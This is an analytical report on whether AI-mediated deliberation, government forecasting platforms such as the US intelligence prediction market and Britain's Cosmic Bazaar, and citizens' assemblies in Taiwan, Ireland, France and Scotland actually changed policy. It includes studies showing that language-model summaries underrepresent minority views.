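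Critics also complain that the machine misuses Habermas's name. They say he treated consensus as something people presuppose when they reason together, never as something a procedure should be designed to produce.

On agreement, the developers reasonably reply that a group statement can record remaining disagreements, and that someone can endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. They also defend privacy, because people who write alone feel less pressure to please the group. But they concede that participants miss the chance to build trust and empathy with one another. Chwalisz and colleagues consider that a serious loss, because they see assemblies partly as training in citizenship. They hypothesize that such training also leads to more trustworthy decisions.

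Critics also object that a language model helped set the agenda by generating the questions. A model trained on past arguments will tend to generate questions about subjects that people already argue about. People did vet the questions, and an organizer could easily write them instead. The mediator's ownership is a harder problem to solve. A public body that wanted advice on how to regulate Google would have an obvious reason not to use a mediator that Google had trained.

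In their 2026 assessment, the developers acknowledge that they have studied only small groups. They warn that a system seeking a very large group's endorsement might produce a short, bland statement. It would also be hard to check whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions reflected those opinions or included some that nobody held. They propose, but have not tested, dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables in clusters of ten, and finally combining the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at every level.

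The experiments also had no political stakes. If a statement could stop a company from releasing a product, some participants would have a reason to exaggerate their views to pull the statement toward them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* lists this as an open problem, along with whether people would take part in good faith. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution (2026)* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. An assembly on AI policy that used such a tool could therefore lose the people whose objections it most needed to hear.

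### What AI summaries leave out

A lone dissenter writes about a fifth of the machine's input in a group of five, but only a thousandth in a public consultation with 1,000 responses, where a summary can easily omit their view.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations? (2025)* tested how well 18 language models summarize people's opinions. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each from Americans and asked them whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Each model then summarized the opinions. The researchers trained a separate model on people's ratings of summaries and used it to score how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

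All the models represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The best and worst models differed by only 0.07 in their average scores across all the qualities the study measured, so choosing a better model may not solve the problem. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap for minorities fell to between 0.001 and 0.002.

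People who feel they are in a minority often aren't. One such respondent in the study, for example, wasn't sure whether tariffs would help and wanted more data, which is not a fringe view. The researchers therefore also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as a claim that tariffs encourage useful conversations about race. The average gap for these opinions was 0.03 to 0.04. The two sets of opinions barely overlapped, so the models were neglecting at least two different kinds of people.

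The scoring model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, although that was much higher than for any general-purpose model. Any short summary has to leave out unusual opinions, and the study didn't test summaries written by people, which might have been no better. But an official who reads only the summary can't see what it leaves out, whether a person or a model wrote it.

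Models can also leave people out for reasons unrelated to how common their views are. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries (2025)* found that whether a speaker appeared in models' summaries of European Parliament debates depended on when they spoke, what language they used and which party they belonged to. Claude models, for example, covered left-wing parties more fully than others.

Agencies that use AI to sort public comments may not notice such errors if they check only the model's average accuracy. *When Models Disagree (2026)*, which examined 1,260 comments on US rules about what shops must stock to accept food stamps, recommends running several models and having people review the cases where the models disagree. That should catch some mistakes, but not an omission that all the models share.

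Another approach is to represent a group's views with several statements instead of one. In *Generative Social Choice (2023)*, an AI system produced five statements to represent the views of 100 Americans on abortion, and 84 of the 100 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the set. The method aims to guarantee proportional representation mathematically, provided the language model correctly predicts what people would support.

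A weaker guarantee of this sort, called justified representation, is common in research on online deliberation. If an organizer chooses five statements for 100 people, any 20 people who all support the same statement must include at least one who supports something on the list. Choosing the five most popular statements can fail this test. If 60 people all support the same five statements, those five fill the list, and the other 40 may support none of them, even if they all support another statement.

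The ordinary version of Polis offers no such guarantee. *Representation with Incomplete Votes (2022)* explains that it is hard to provide one when most votes are missing. In Taiwan's consultation on ride-sharing, the average participant voted on about 5% of the 197 comments. The guarantee is also quite weak. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation (2026)* points out that when an organizer wants seven statements, two very popular ones may be enough to satisfy the guarantee, so the other five could be near copies of those two.

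The simplest safeguard is probably to show people the draft and let them object. In the Habermas Machine experiments, this raised the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36. Chwalisz and colleagues report that practitioners compare an unreviewed AI summary to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions, and prefer a draft that a facilitator has checked and the group then revises together. This review takes up time that many organizers hoped AI would save.

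### How the process looks to people who weren't there

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* discusses the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that, even when an assembly is perfectly representative, nearly all of the people whose will it is supposed to express took no part in it, and most have probably never heard of it. High endorsement among participants is not evidence that these people will accept the result.

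The Habermas Machine experiments don't fill this gap, because their 155 outside judges rated the quality of the statements rather than saying whether they would accept a decision based on one. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that software could help by letting very large groups take part, which would narrow the gap between those who deliberate and those affected by the decision.

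But AI could also make outsiders more suspicious. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that introducing AI where people already distrust it could undermine trust in the whole process. They give the example of electronic voting, where the technology exists but infrastructure, culture and a lack of trust have held back its adoption.

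## Usage records and interviews from forecasting platforms in government

Governments have built several forecasting platforms for their own staff, and thousands of officials have taken part, but hardly any of the forecasts seem to have reached decision-makers. The best-documented case is the US intelligence agencies' internal prediction market, which Stastny and Lehner compared with analysts' reports.

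### The Intelligence Community Prediction Market

In 2003 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, set up a prediction market on geopolitical events and shut it down the same year after a controversy about betting on national security (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, 2022). IARPA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence tried again in 2010. Any employee or contractor with top-secret clearance could trade on the new market, which used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

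*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Those figures come from a 2018 presentation, so the final totals were probably higher. But one official estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports over its lifetime.

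The estimate is one person's recollection, and citations are an imperfect measure of influence. An analyst might revise a draft after checking the market price without citing it, or might cite a price that no reader notices. The same official said the market's output was hard to cite in the form that finished reports require, which would have kept the count low even among analysts who found it useful.

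The market never had a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, first took responsibility for getting the forecasts into analysis, then handed the program back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. No other office took over the market, and the funding ran out in 2020.

Forecasts from the ACE tournaments were used even less, although the best of them were more accurate than the market's. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module, but none of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include the project's forecasts in a finished report. Analysts were less likely to come across these forecasts because the forecasters were volunteers outside government.

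Most other American programs have ended too. Ciocca and colleagues list 14 since 1994, and 11 of them had shut down by 2021, not counting the market. Some were research projects that reached their planned end. Others fell into what defense officials call the "valley of death", where a technology has outgrown its research budget but isn't yet mature enough for anyone to buy.

### Why officials thought the market failed

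Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, from regional analysts to a national security adviser. They sorted the answers under five possible obstacles, and an answer could count toward more than one.

| Obstacle | Interviewees | Typical comments |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is in charge |
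| Lack of interest in probabilities | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers can't act on a percentage |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 12 (48%) | Analysts and readers don't know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Analysts are too busy to try a new platform |
| Opaque methods | 2 (8%) | People discount a number if they can't see where it came from |

Some analysts may have seen the market as a threat to their careers. It gave a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's, and one interviewee thought that middle managers would fear a record of their mistakes. An analyst who never used the market admitted having considered it a pastime for bored colleagues.

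The order of the top three obstacles means little, because only three people separate first place from third. The large gap between those three and the other two is statistically significant, but it may partly reflect the question people were asked. The researchers based their count mainly on answers about the best way to turn new forecasting initiatives into permanent programs, and people answering that question will naturally talk about sponsors and budgets rather than confusing interfaces. The coding was also permissive, since an answer could count toward an obstacle if any of the three researchers saw a connection, although they discussed disagreements until they agreed.

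Ciocca and colleagues also report on 25 interviews, and several quotations match those in the other study almost word for word, so the two publications seem to share at least some interviews. But Ciocca and colleagues emphasize ease of use and explaining where a forecast comes from much more. They mainly describe what people wanted from a future platform, and many wanted to know who the forecasters were and how the method worked. The 8% figures are therefore weak evidence that ease of use and explanations don't matter.

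The sample may also have skewed the findings. Samotin and colleagues recruited people through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, then added colleagues whom those people suggested. They accept that the group was probably unrepresentative but say it isn't clear how that would bias the explanations. One likely bias is that people who know and like a tool will blame its failure on the agencies rather than on the tool. The researchers weren't neutral either, since Horowitz had been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project.

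Most interviewees who mentioned a lack of interest thought one senior "champion" could solve the problem. For example, if a few crowd forecasts appeared in the president's daily brief, other offices might start using them in the hope of reaching the president too. Sixty percent of interviewees also favored requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to treat this as a formality. The National Intelligence Council had previously given back responsibility for the market, but eight interviewees said it should run a future platform.

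### Cosmic Bazaar and Downing Street

For a while, Britain had such a champion in Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser. In February 2020, Cummings told journalists to read Tetlock's work on superforecasters instead of listening to political pundits, according to the BBC article *Andrew Sabisky*. He said this just after Sabisky, a Downing Street adviser and self-described superforecaster, had resigned over past comments on pregnancies, eugenics and race.

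The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a government unit, had already asked 81 officials to put probabilities on near-future events. In early 2020 it asked departments for questions they cared about, such as when an essential IT upgrade would be working.

The government launched its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, that April. Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). They could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. About 200 people a month forecast regularly, on 30 to 40 open questions. In October 2020, forecasts about Mozambique suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was higher than officials had thought, which prompted others to look more closely. This example plausibly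 shows forecasts redirecting attention, but it doesn't show them changing a decision.

Ciocca and colleagues asked whether Cosmic Bazaar, the British platform, could be "a model for success", and their evidence was mostly its wide participation. They gave no accuracy scores for the platform and no count of reports that used it. The American market also had many participants. If its 190,000 forecasts came in over about eight years, it averaged roughly 24,000 a year, more than twice as many as Cosmic Bazaar received in its first year.

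Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023. That year it shared a set of questions with an American platform, which closed on 1 January 2024. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of off-the-shelf crowd forecasting software, so officials were still interested. However, a former Treasury adviser who now works on forecasting says the UK has closed its internal platform. The government does not appear to have published a date, a reason or an evaluation.

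Downing Street also reportedly created and then disbanded a forecasting operation of its own. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) describes a talk in which Laura Gilbert, formerly of Downing Street's data science team, recalled policy experts dismissing the team's models. Cosmic Bazaar ran for years after Cummings left Downing Street in late 2020, so it didn't depend on his support. But high-level enthusiasm evidently wasn't enough to make forecasting a permanent part of British government.

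One group of analysts, a unit called ICJU, did become part of the government's routine during the same period. It assessed evidence from other countries and was in weekly contact with the prime minister's office. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), an official quotes the cabinet secretary's view in September 2020 that the unit's work was "part of almost every decision" on Covid. The witness was defending the unit's record, and senior officials are often generous in letters of thanks, but nobody seems to have said anything similar about a forecasting platform.

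### Programs since 2022

The National Intelligence Council announced in 2021 that it would try crowd forecasting again. The first of three planned platforms, INFER, opened to the public in February 2022, with questions on AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. The other two were meant for government staff. INFER (2023) announced joint questions with Cosmic Bazaar, and one of its researchers said both platforms had a "positive impact" on policy but gave no example. INFER has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

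It is unclear how much of the plan for government staff survived. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the administration that took office in 2025, urged the Director of National Intelligence to "resume" work on crowd forecasting, which suggests that work had stopped. It proposed that RAND or a similar body run a new program and that decision-makers help write the questions.

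Officials can now also look up prices on public prediction markets without running their own platform. There seems to be no good record of how often they do so or whether it affects their decisions.

In 2022, Ciocca and colleagues asked their interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform in the next five to ten years. The average answer was 74%. That period runs from 2027 to 2032, so it is too early to score the forecast. The interviewees were also more interested in the subject than most officials are.

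### What practitioners think went wrong

People who have tried to sell forecasts to governments often blame the questions. Tournaments need questions that resolve clearly and soon, or players lose interest. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, by a veteran of the Good Judgment Project, says a typical tournament question is whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date, while an official wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. The Federation of American Scientists likewise says that IARPA favored questions that were easy to write and resolve over ones that mattered for policy.

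Letting officials write the questions would help, but many don't know what to ask, and a platform that only answers questions will miss any danger that nobody has asked about. The former Treasury adviser says senior officials often can't tell which risks deserve their attention, and that developers of AI forecasting tools keep hearing the same from potential users.

Even a relevant forecast may reach decision-makers without its probability. In Britain, advice to a minister passes through senior officials and the minister's private office. The former Treasury adviser expects them to send back a bare percentage as too technical, and recalls ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) gives a much older American example of the harm that leaving out the number can do. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff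 gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but the report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance", which Kennedy took as encouragement.

The agencies have since tied their standard phrases to ranges of probability, but the ranges are wide. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%. Most people interviewed for the 2022 report said they would prefer percentages. This seems inconsistent with the finding that 56% of much the same group blamed a lack of interest in probabilities, unless they mostly meant other people's lack of interest.

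Many decision-makers want an explanation more than a number. Michael Story, a forecaster and Good Judgment veteran, recalls Cummings saying that some of the most useful material to reach Downing Street during the pandemic helped people think through their options by describing how the situation worked, rather than by forecasting. Superforecasters could also supply such descriptions. Story says most of their useful pandemic insights appeared on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefings rather than on official platforms.

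The former Treasury adviser still sees a use for numerical probabilities in meetings. If two colleagues both call an outcome "likely" and then write down 50% and 90%, they have found a disagreement to discuss. This works even if neither is an especially good forecaster.

### Whether the forecasts were worth their cost

These complaints suggest that officials may have ignored the forecasts because they weren't worth much. The Good Judgment veteran thinks forecasters prefer to blame bureaucracy and ignorance because those explanations are more flattering to them. When company leaders want to run internal tournaments, the veteran nearly always advises against it. A platform usually costs at least six figures, few employees enjoy forecasting, and companies learn more about the forecasters than about the world.

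The interviews can't rule this out, because "lack of interest" covers both officials who missed the value of a good forecast and officials who correctly judged that a particular forecast was no use to them. One interviewee thought the platforms were meant to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". The five analysts in Mandel's reanalysis did about as well on their own as the market, so even the accuracy gain may have been small, and an analyst who saw little added value in the market may have been right.

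Another interviewee said that most high-stakes decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is often true, but under the weather forecasters' rule, the difference matters whenever a precaution costs between 20% and 40% of the loss it would prevent. Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which small differences in probability affected national security professionals' decisions.

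The cost argument is weaker for governments than for companies. Suppose a platform costs $1 million a year and a better decision about a war is worth $1 billion. The platform pays for itself if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of producing that decision. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, goes further in a quotation that opens the Federation of American Scientists' memo, saying that because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions, forecasts even one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions. But most one-point changes in a forecast wouldn't alter any decision, and no forecast has that value if it never reaches the people deciding.

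The market also took up staff time. If each of its 190,000 forecasts took five minutes, the total was about nine working years, which is small for the US intelligence agencies over a decade but a lot for 10 to 20 citations.

These platforms' forecasts were probably worth little to senior decision-makers. This doesn't show that better-chosen forecasts would also be worth little, or that the agencies were right to stop trying. The forecaster Eli Lifland suspects that crowd forecasting could be useful, but knew of few cases in which it had affected an important decision (*elifland's shortform*). By 2026 another highly ranked forecaster was arguing, in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, that the field was a solution in search of a problem.

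The Good Judgment veteran does recommend tournaments for finding skilled forecasters, and for subjects that people have strong reasons to lie about or are too emotional to judge well. A company's estimate of the danger from its own unreleased AI model could easily be such a case.

### What better accuracy and cheap AI forecasts would change

More accurate forecasts would remove few of these obstacles. Accuracy was mentioned by 48% of interviewees, but they mostly meant that people didn't know how good the existing forecasts were. As Hanson argued in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), scoring forecasts isn't enough unless people also respect the scores.

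Cheap AI forecasts would probably help more.

| Obstacle | Better accuracy | Cheap AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the platform and of keeping forecasters interested | No change | Mostly removed |
| Questions chosen because they are easy to score | No change | Reduced, since officials can ask their own |
| Numbers without reasons | No change | Reduced, if the reasons are sound |
| Ignorance of the track record | Little change | Little change |
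| No office in charge | No change | Less important for informal use |
| Fear of a record of mistakes | Possibly worse | Possibly worse |
| Officials who remove numbers from advice | Little change | Little change |

An AI forecaster can answer questions that people would find too dull to forecast. An official could break "How worried should we be about North Korea?" into thirty smaller questions, get answers with reasons the same afternoon, and ask again after the next missile test. The AI could also suggest questions the official hadn't thought of, although no evidence here shows that it would suggest the right ones. For secret subjects, the agency would need a system that runs on its classified network.

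An official who asks questions that nobody can score gives up the track record that was the main reason to trust the forecast. Ciocca and colleagues warn that people already distrust AI systems as black boxes. Written explanations may reassure them, but a language model can write a persuasive explanation for a bad forecast.

The obstacles inside institutions would change least. An analyst who fears looking wrong compared with a crowd of colleagues may be even less willing to publish an AI forecast that contradicts the official assessment. The analyst might consult the forecast privately, which could improve the report but would leave no citation for researchers to count.

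## Case studies of what public deliberation changed in policy

Public deliberation seems to have influenced governments more than forecasting platforms have. Taiwan regulated Uber after an online consultation, Ireland legalized abortion after a citizens' assembly recommended it, and France passed a climate law that drew on proposals from 150 people chosen by lottery. But governments also adopt recommendations that match what they already planned to do, and organizers often count these as successes.

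### How researchers trace a decision back to an assembly

After Berlin's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate policy, the city government said it had fully or partly taken up 43 of the assembly's 47 recommendations. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026), a dissertation on six European climate assemblies, found that only two of the Berlin recommendations had changed a decision. Most of the others covered things the city already did or planned to do.

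Earlier studies mostly compared recommendations with later policy documents, which can show a match but not what caused it. Pfeffer asks whether the decision would have been identical if the assembly had never met. The research team read documents from before and after each assembly, then asked ministry officials and other insiders what would have happened without it.

The team weighed the answers using Bayesian process tracing. For each piece of evidence, a researcher considers how likely it would be if the assembly had influenced the decision and how likely if it had not. The ratio of these two likelihoods determines how far the evidence should change the researcher's mind.

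Suppose there is a 10% chance that an assembly influenced a new law, and the government then announces that the law follows the assembly's advice. Governments like to look responsive, so the announcement might be 90% likely if the assembly mattered and 80% likely if it didn't. The announcement therefore raises the chance of influence only from 10% to 11%. Suppose instead that a ministry official admits the ministry would have lost the argument without the assembly. If that admission is eight times as likely when the assembly mattered as when it didn't, the chance rises to 47%.

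Pfeffer's coders made rough judgments of this kind rather than calculating. Two people coded each recommendation and recorded "high uncertainty" if neither explanation was clearly better. If policy moved in the recommended direction but they found no other good sign of influence, they recorded no impact. This rule keeps assemblies from getting credit for coincidences, but it probably misses some real influence, such as when a report swayed a minister who never mentioned it.

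### vTaiwan and the Uber case

In the spring of 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for about three weeks over a trade agreement with China. Volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists, broadcast and documented the protest. According to Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021), a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, went to a g0v event that December and asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy rationally. The volunteers built vTaiwan, a consultation process with four stages:

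1. Volunteers and the responsible ministry agree to take up an issue.
2. For about a month, anyone can ask officials questions and vote on other people's statements in Polis, the program that maps opinion groups.
3. Experts and interested parties discuss the results at a meeting that the public can watch online.
4. Participants and officials work out where they roughly agree, and organizers turn this into a guideline or a draft law.

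The government could refuse to start the process on an issue. It could also reject the result, although organizers expected it to explain why.

The first test, in August 2015, was about Uber, according to *vTaiwan* by the Computational Democracy Project, the group behind Polis. The government considered Uber a transport company that had to follow taxi laws, while Uber called itself a technology company that needed fewer rules, according to another article titled *vTaiwan*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The British innovation foundation Nesta credits vTaiwan with the ratification of several ride-sharing rules.

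This may be the best-known success of any deliberation software, but the evidence that it influenced policy is fairly weak. The government already wanted to regulate Uber as a transport company, so it would probably have done so in some form without the consultation. The consultation may have changed the details, or made the rules easier for Uber and the taxi drivers to accept. To find out, someone would have to compare the final rules with what the transport ministry was planning beforehand.

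vTaiwan has a somewhat better case on online alcohol sales, a subject on which civil society activists had disagreed with one another. Horton (2018), in *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, reported for MIT Technology Review that the process had helped to find agreement on deadlocked issues like this one. If a dispute has gone nowhere under ordinary procedures and ends soon after a consultation, the consultation is a more plausible cause. But deadlocks also end for other reasons, such as a new minister.

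### The 80% figure

Accounts of vTaiwan often say that 80% of its cases led to action. The claim probably originated with vTaiwan itself, whose website, *Where do we go as a society?* (2023), makes it without listing the cases or defining "action". *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of the book *Plurality*, repeats it. Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the book, became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016 and worked closely with vTaiwan.

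| Source | Number of cases | What happened in 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, on the position in August 2018 | 26 | "Government action" |
| Participedia | 30 | The government "executed" the proposals |
| vTaiwan | More than 28 | "Some decisive government action" |
| Plurality | 28 | "Legislative action" |

These are four different claims. An agency that issues a guideline has taken government action, but it hasn't legislated and may not have done what participants proposed.

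Tang gave a more modest account in January 2020 to Beth Noveck, who ran New York University's Governance Lab, and a colleague. They had been citing 26 pieces of legislation and asked if the number was still right. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2020), Tang said that the number hadn't changed much and that "a few" had gone from draft to being passed by parliament. Eighty percent of 26 is about 21, so the claim about legislation can only be true if it includes drafts.

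The number of participants has a similar problem. Noveck later wrote that vTaiwan had enabled over 200,000 people to help write those 26 pieces of legislation. Participedia gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list, and cites a 2017 Nesta report in which individual Polis discussions had 350 to 2,300 participants. Even if all 26 cases had drawn 2,300 people and nobody had taken part twice, the total would be about 60,000.

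### What became of vTaiwan

In 2018, Noveck was fairly hopeful about vTaiwan, telling Horton that it was "far more institutionalized" than similar projects elsewhere. She later concluded in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that the platform's early success had not led to lasting impact. She was responding to a Daily Beast article that quoted Jason Hsu, a former legislator and co-creator of vTaiwan. Hsu said that the platform hadn't been used for any major decisions since 2018, and that legislators didn't take it seriously because the government had no duty to adopt its recommendations.

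Hsu had sat in parliament for the opposition, so he had some reason to be critical. But Tang's account from January 2020 supports his main point. Tang mentioned only one current case, on electric scooters, which had produced an agreement among the interested parties but no regulation. The volunteers still met for dinner every Wednesday but had mostly moved on to other projects, such as checking presidential candidates' claims.

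Tang thought the more important result was that vTaiwan had inspired other processes. These included a network of participation officers, civil servants who run similar consultations inside government, and legal "sandboxes" in which companies can test new financial products or self-driving vehicles under relaxed rules. vTaiwan says it helped pass the law behind the financial sandbox. A tool can influence government by being copied, but that is even harder to trace than its influence on a single law.

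The Digital Communications Act, a bill that came out of vTaiwan, would have fixed the weakness that Hsu described. One clause empowered citizen-led forums on issues that cut across ministries and required the cabinet to respond to them. Parliament didn't pass the bill. Tang attributed this to a technicality, since the bill gave the job to the cabinet and both main parties had promised a new digital ministry. Taiwan created the ministry in 2022, with Tang at its head. Even so, Plurality lists the lack of any mandate for government responses among the reasons for vTaiwan's decline, along with the pandemic, the amount of volunteer work required and the narrow range of subjects.

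vTaiwan still exists, but without direct government support. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes a group of five to seven active volunteers in 2025, whose events drew about 50 people each. One of them said that they had no figures on how many policies their work had shaped. They looked instead for indirect signs, such as whether officials invited them to further consultations.

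### Join and Engaged California

The volunteers used Join, the government's own participation platform, to petition for changes to a new law against fraud. The petition passed the official signature threshold, and a follow-up meeting was due in October 2025.

Unlike vTaiwan, Join requires officials to respond to any proposal that gets enough support, as Plurality explains. Join also lets people comment on draft regulations and follow how the government spends its budget. It covers ordinary subjects, such as what time high schools should start, while vTaiwan dealt mostly with technology.

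Join is also much bigger than vTaiwan. By January 2020 it had received more than 10 million visitors in a country of 23 million, and Plurality reports an average of 11,000 different visitors a day. Participation officers picked two cases a month for closer work with the people affected, and had completed 60. The government has clearly adopted Join, which can't be said of vTaiwan today.

Visits and ministry responses don't show that Join influenced policy. A visitor may only have read a page, and a ministry can meet its duty to respond by explaining why it won't act. Nobody seems to have examined Join's petitions to see which decisions would have been different without them. There is reason for caution, since Noveck reports that Madrid's platform attracted almost half a million sign-ups and 28,000 proposals from 2015 onward, but only one proposal became policy.

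California followed Taiwan's example in February 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom launched a state platform called Engaged California. Its first subject was recovery from that January's wildfires around Los Angeles. A petition on Taiwan's Join platform can force officials to address a subject they would rather avoid, but in California the state chose the subject. That probably made it easier to get agencies to listen. It also makes residents' influence harder to detect, because the agencies were already working on the recovery and would have done many of the things residents asked for anyway.

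### Ireland's assembly on abortion

Citizens' assemblies are much slower and more expensive than online consultations, but there is better evidence that they influence policy. The most famous case is Ireland, whose constitution had banned nearly all abortions since 1983. In July 2016, parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge. It considered abortion over five weekends from November 2016 to April 2017, and 64% of the members who voted wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee reviewed the assembly's report that autumn and then recommended allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban, and parliament passed a law with the 12-week limit that December.

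This might have happened without the assembly. Campaigners had demanded a referendum for years, and 99 people whom most voters had never met can't have created such a large majority. Pfeffer writes that Irish politicians widely accepted the need for change but feared a backlash from their voters. The assembly let them share the blame with a group of ordinary people who had studied the subject.

On that account, the assembly probably didn't determine whether Ireland would change its abortion law, but it may well have affected when and how far the law changed. Many politicians had expected a narrower proposal, such as one limited to rape and fatal conditions. The assembly's vote put abortion on request on the committee's agenda, which would have been risky for a party leader to do alone. This account is plausible, but it covers a single country, and Pfeffer's comparison can't confirm it because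 it includes only climate assemblies.

### France's climate convention

France's assembly grew out of the yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax meant to help the climate. President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the assembly's proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum. The 150 members met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, and a team of lawyers helped them write proposals that could become law. The government then drafted a climate law based on their report, and parliament passed it in 2021.

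Many French people thought Macron had broken his promise, because the government rejected some proposals and weakened others. The members had wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes.

*Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of the convention's proposals and another 51% in a modified form. The government favored incentives over regulation and was more likely to act on detailed proposals. Some of the proposals hadn't been part of the political debate before the convention met.

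Those figures measure how much of the report became policy, whatever the reason. Pfeffer used a stricter measure and found that 48 of the French recommendations, or 33%, had changed a decision. The two studies counted slightly differently, but if both are about right, fewer than half of the proposals that France adopted in some form can be confidently credited to the convention.

The clearest example is the law's requirement that France halve the rate at which it builds over natural and farm land, and bring that rate to net zero by 2050. One insider told Pfeffer's team that the convention had helped win a dispute between ministries that had long been lost. Another said that the ecology ministry had won arguments it would probably have lost to the economy ministry.

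People from the ecology ministry may overstate the convention's influence, since they wanted the policies and it suits them to say that the public did too. But they would also have had a reason to take the credit themselves, and the team also interviewed people outside the ministries. The finding that the convention changed some French decisions seems solid, though the exact number is uncertain.

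### Scotland's climate assembly

Scotland's parliament required a climate assembly in a 2019 law, and the Scottish government commissioned it. Its 105 members met over seven weekends from November 2020 to March 2021. Pfeffer describes the assembly's design as sophisticated. Most of its recommendations went further than existing policy, but none had any traceable effect on a policy decision.

In *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, Einhauser (2025) studied the Scottish case in detail and identified two main problems. Some recommendations were of poor quality and, more importantly, the government that commissioned the assembly didn't support it enough. Pfeffer adds that some people in government saw the assembly as something parliament had imposed on them.

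Einhauser also worked on Pfeffer's study, so the two results are not independent. But Einhauser cites an earlier evaluation, by Andrews and colleagues, that also suggested little impact. That evaluation relied mainly on the Scottish government's response, a type of source that normally makes an assembly look more influential than it was.

### From mandate to decision

All three assemblies took about two years or more to get from mandate to decision. The times in the table run from when someone with authority called for the assembly. Scotland's assembly didn't change a decision, so its time ends at the government's formal response.

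| Assembly | Mandate | Members deliberate | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, on abortion | Parliament's resolution, July 2016 | November 2016 to April 2017 | Referendum, May 2018 | 22 months |
| France | Macron's announcement, April 2019 | October 2019 to June 2020 | Climate law, August 2021 | 28 months |
| Scotland | Climate act, October 2019 | November 2020 to March 2021 | Government response, December 2021 | 26 months |

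The members' own work took up less than a third of the time in each case. Organizers spent the months before it recruiting members and planning, and officials and politicians spent the months after it on reports, committees and legislation. Software that halved the time members need to reach agreement would therefore have saved Ireland two or three months out of 22. Some of the other steps could go faster in an emergency, but the Irish constitution can't be changed without a referendum, and French ministries will still argue over a law even if citizens write the first draft quickly.

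### Six climate assemblies compared

Pfeffer's comparison is the best evidence on how often assemblies change decisions, because it includes failures as well as famous successes. It covers 488 recommendations from five national assemblies and Berlin's. The team used 410 documents and contacted more than 450 people. It got answers from 76 insiders, 56 through interviews or in writing and 20 through a survey.

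| Assembly | Who initiated or commissioned it | Members | Budget | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | Government | 150 | €4.5 million | 48 (33%) |
| UK, 2020 | Parliament | 108 | £520,000 | 0 |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | Parliament and government | 105 | £1.4 million | 0 |
| Germany, 2021 | Civil society groups | 160 | €1.9 million | 0 |
| Austria, 2022 | Citizens and government | 100 | €2 million | 1 (1%) |
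| Berlin, 2022 | Citizens and government | 100 | €450,000 | 2 (4%) |

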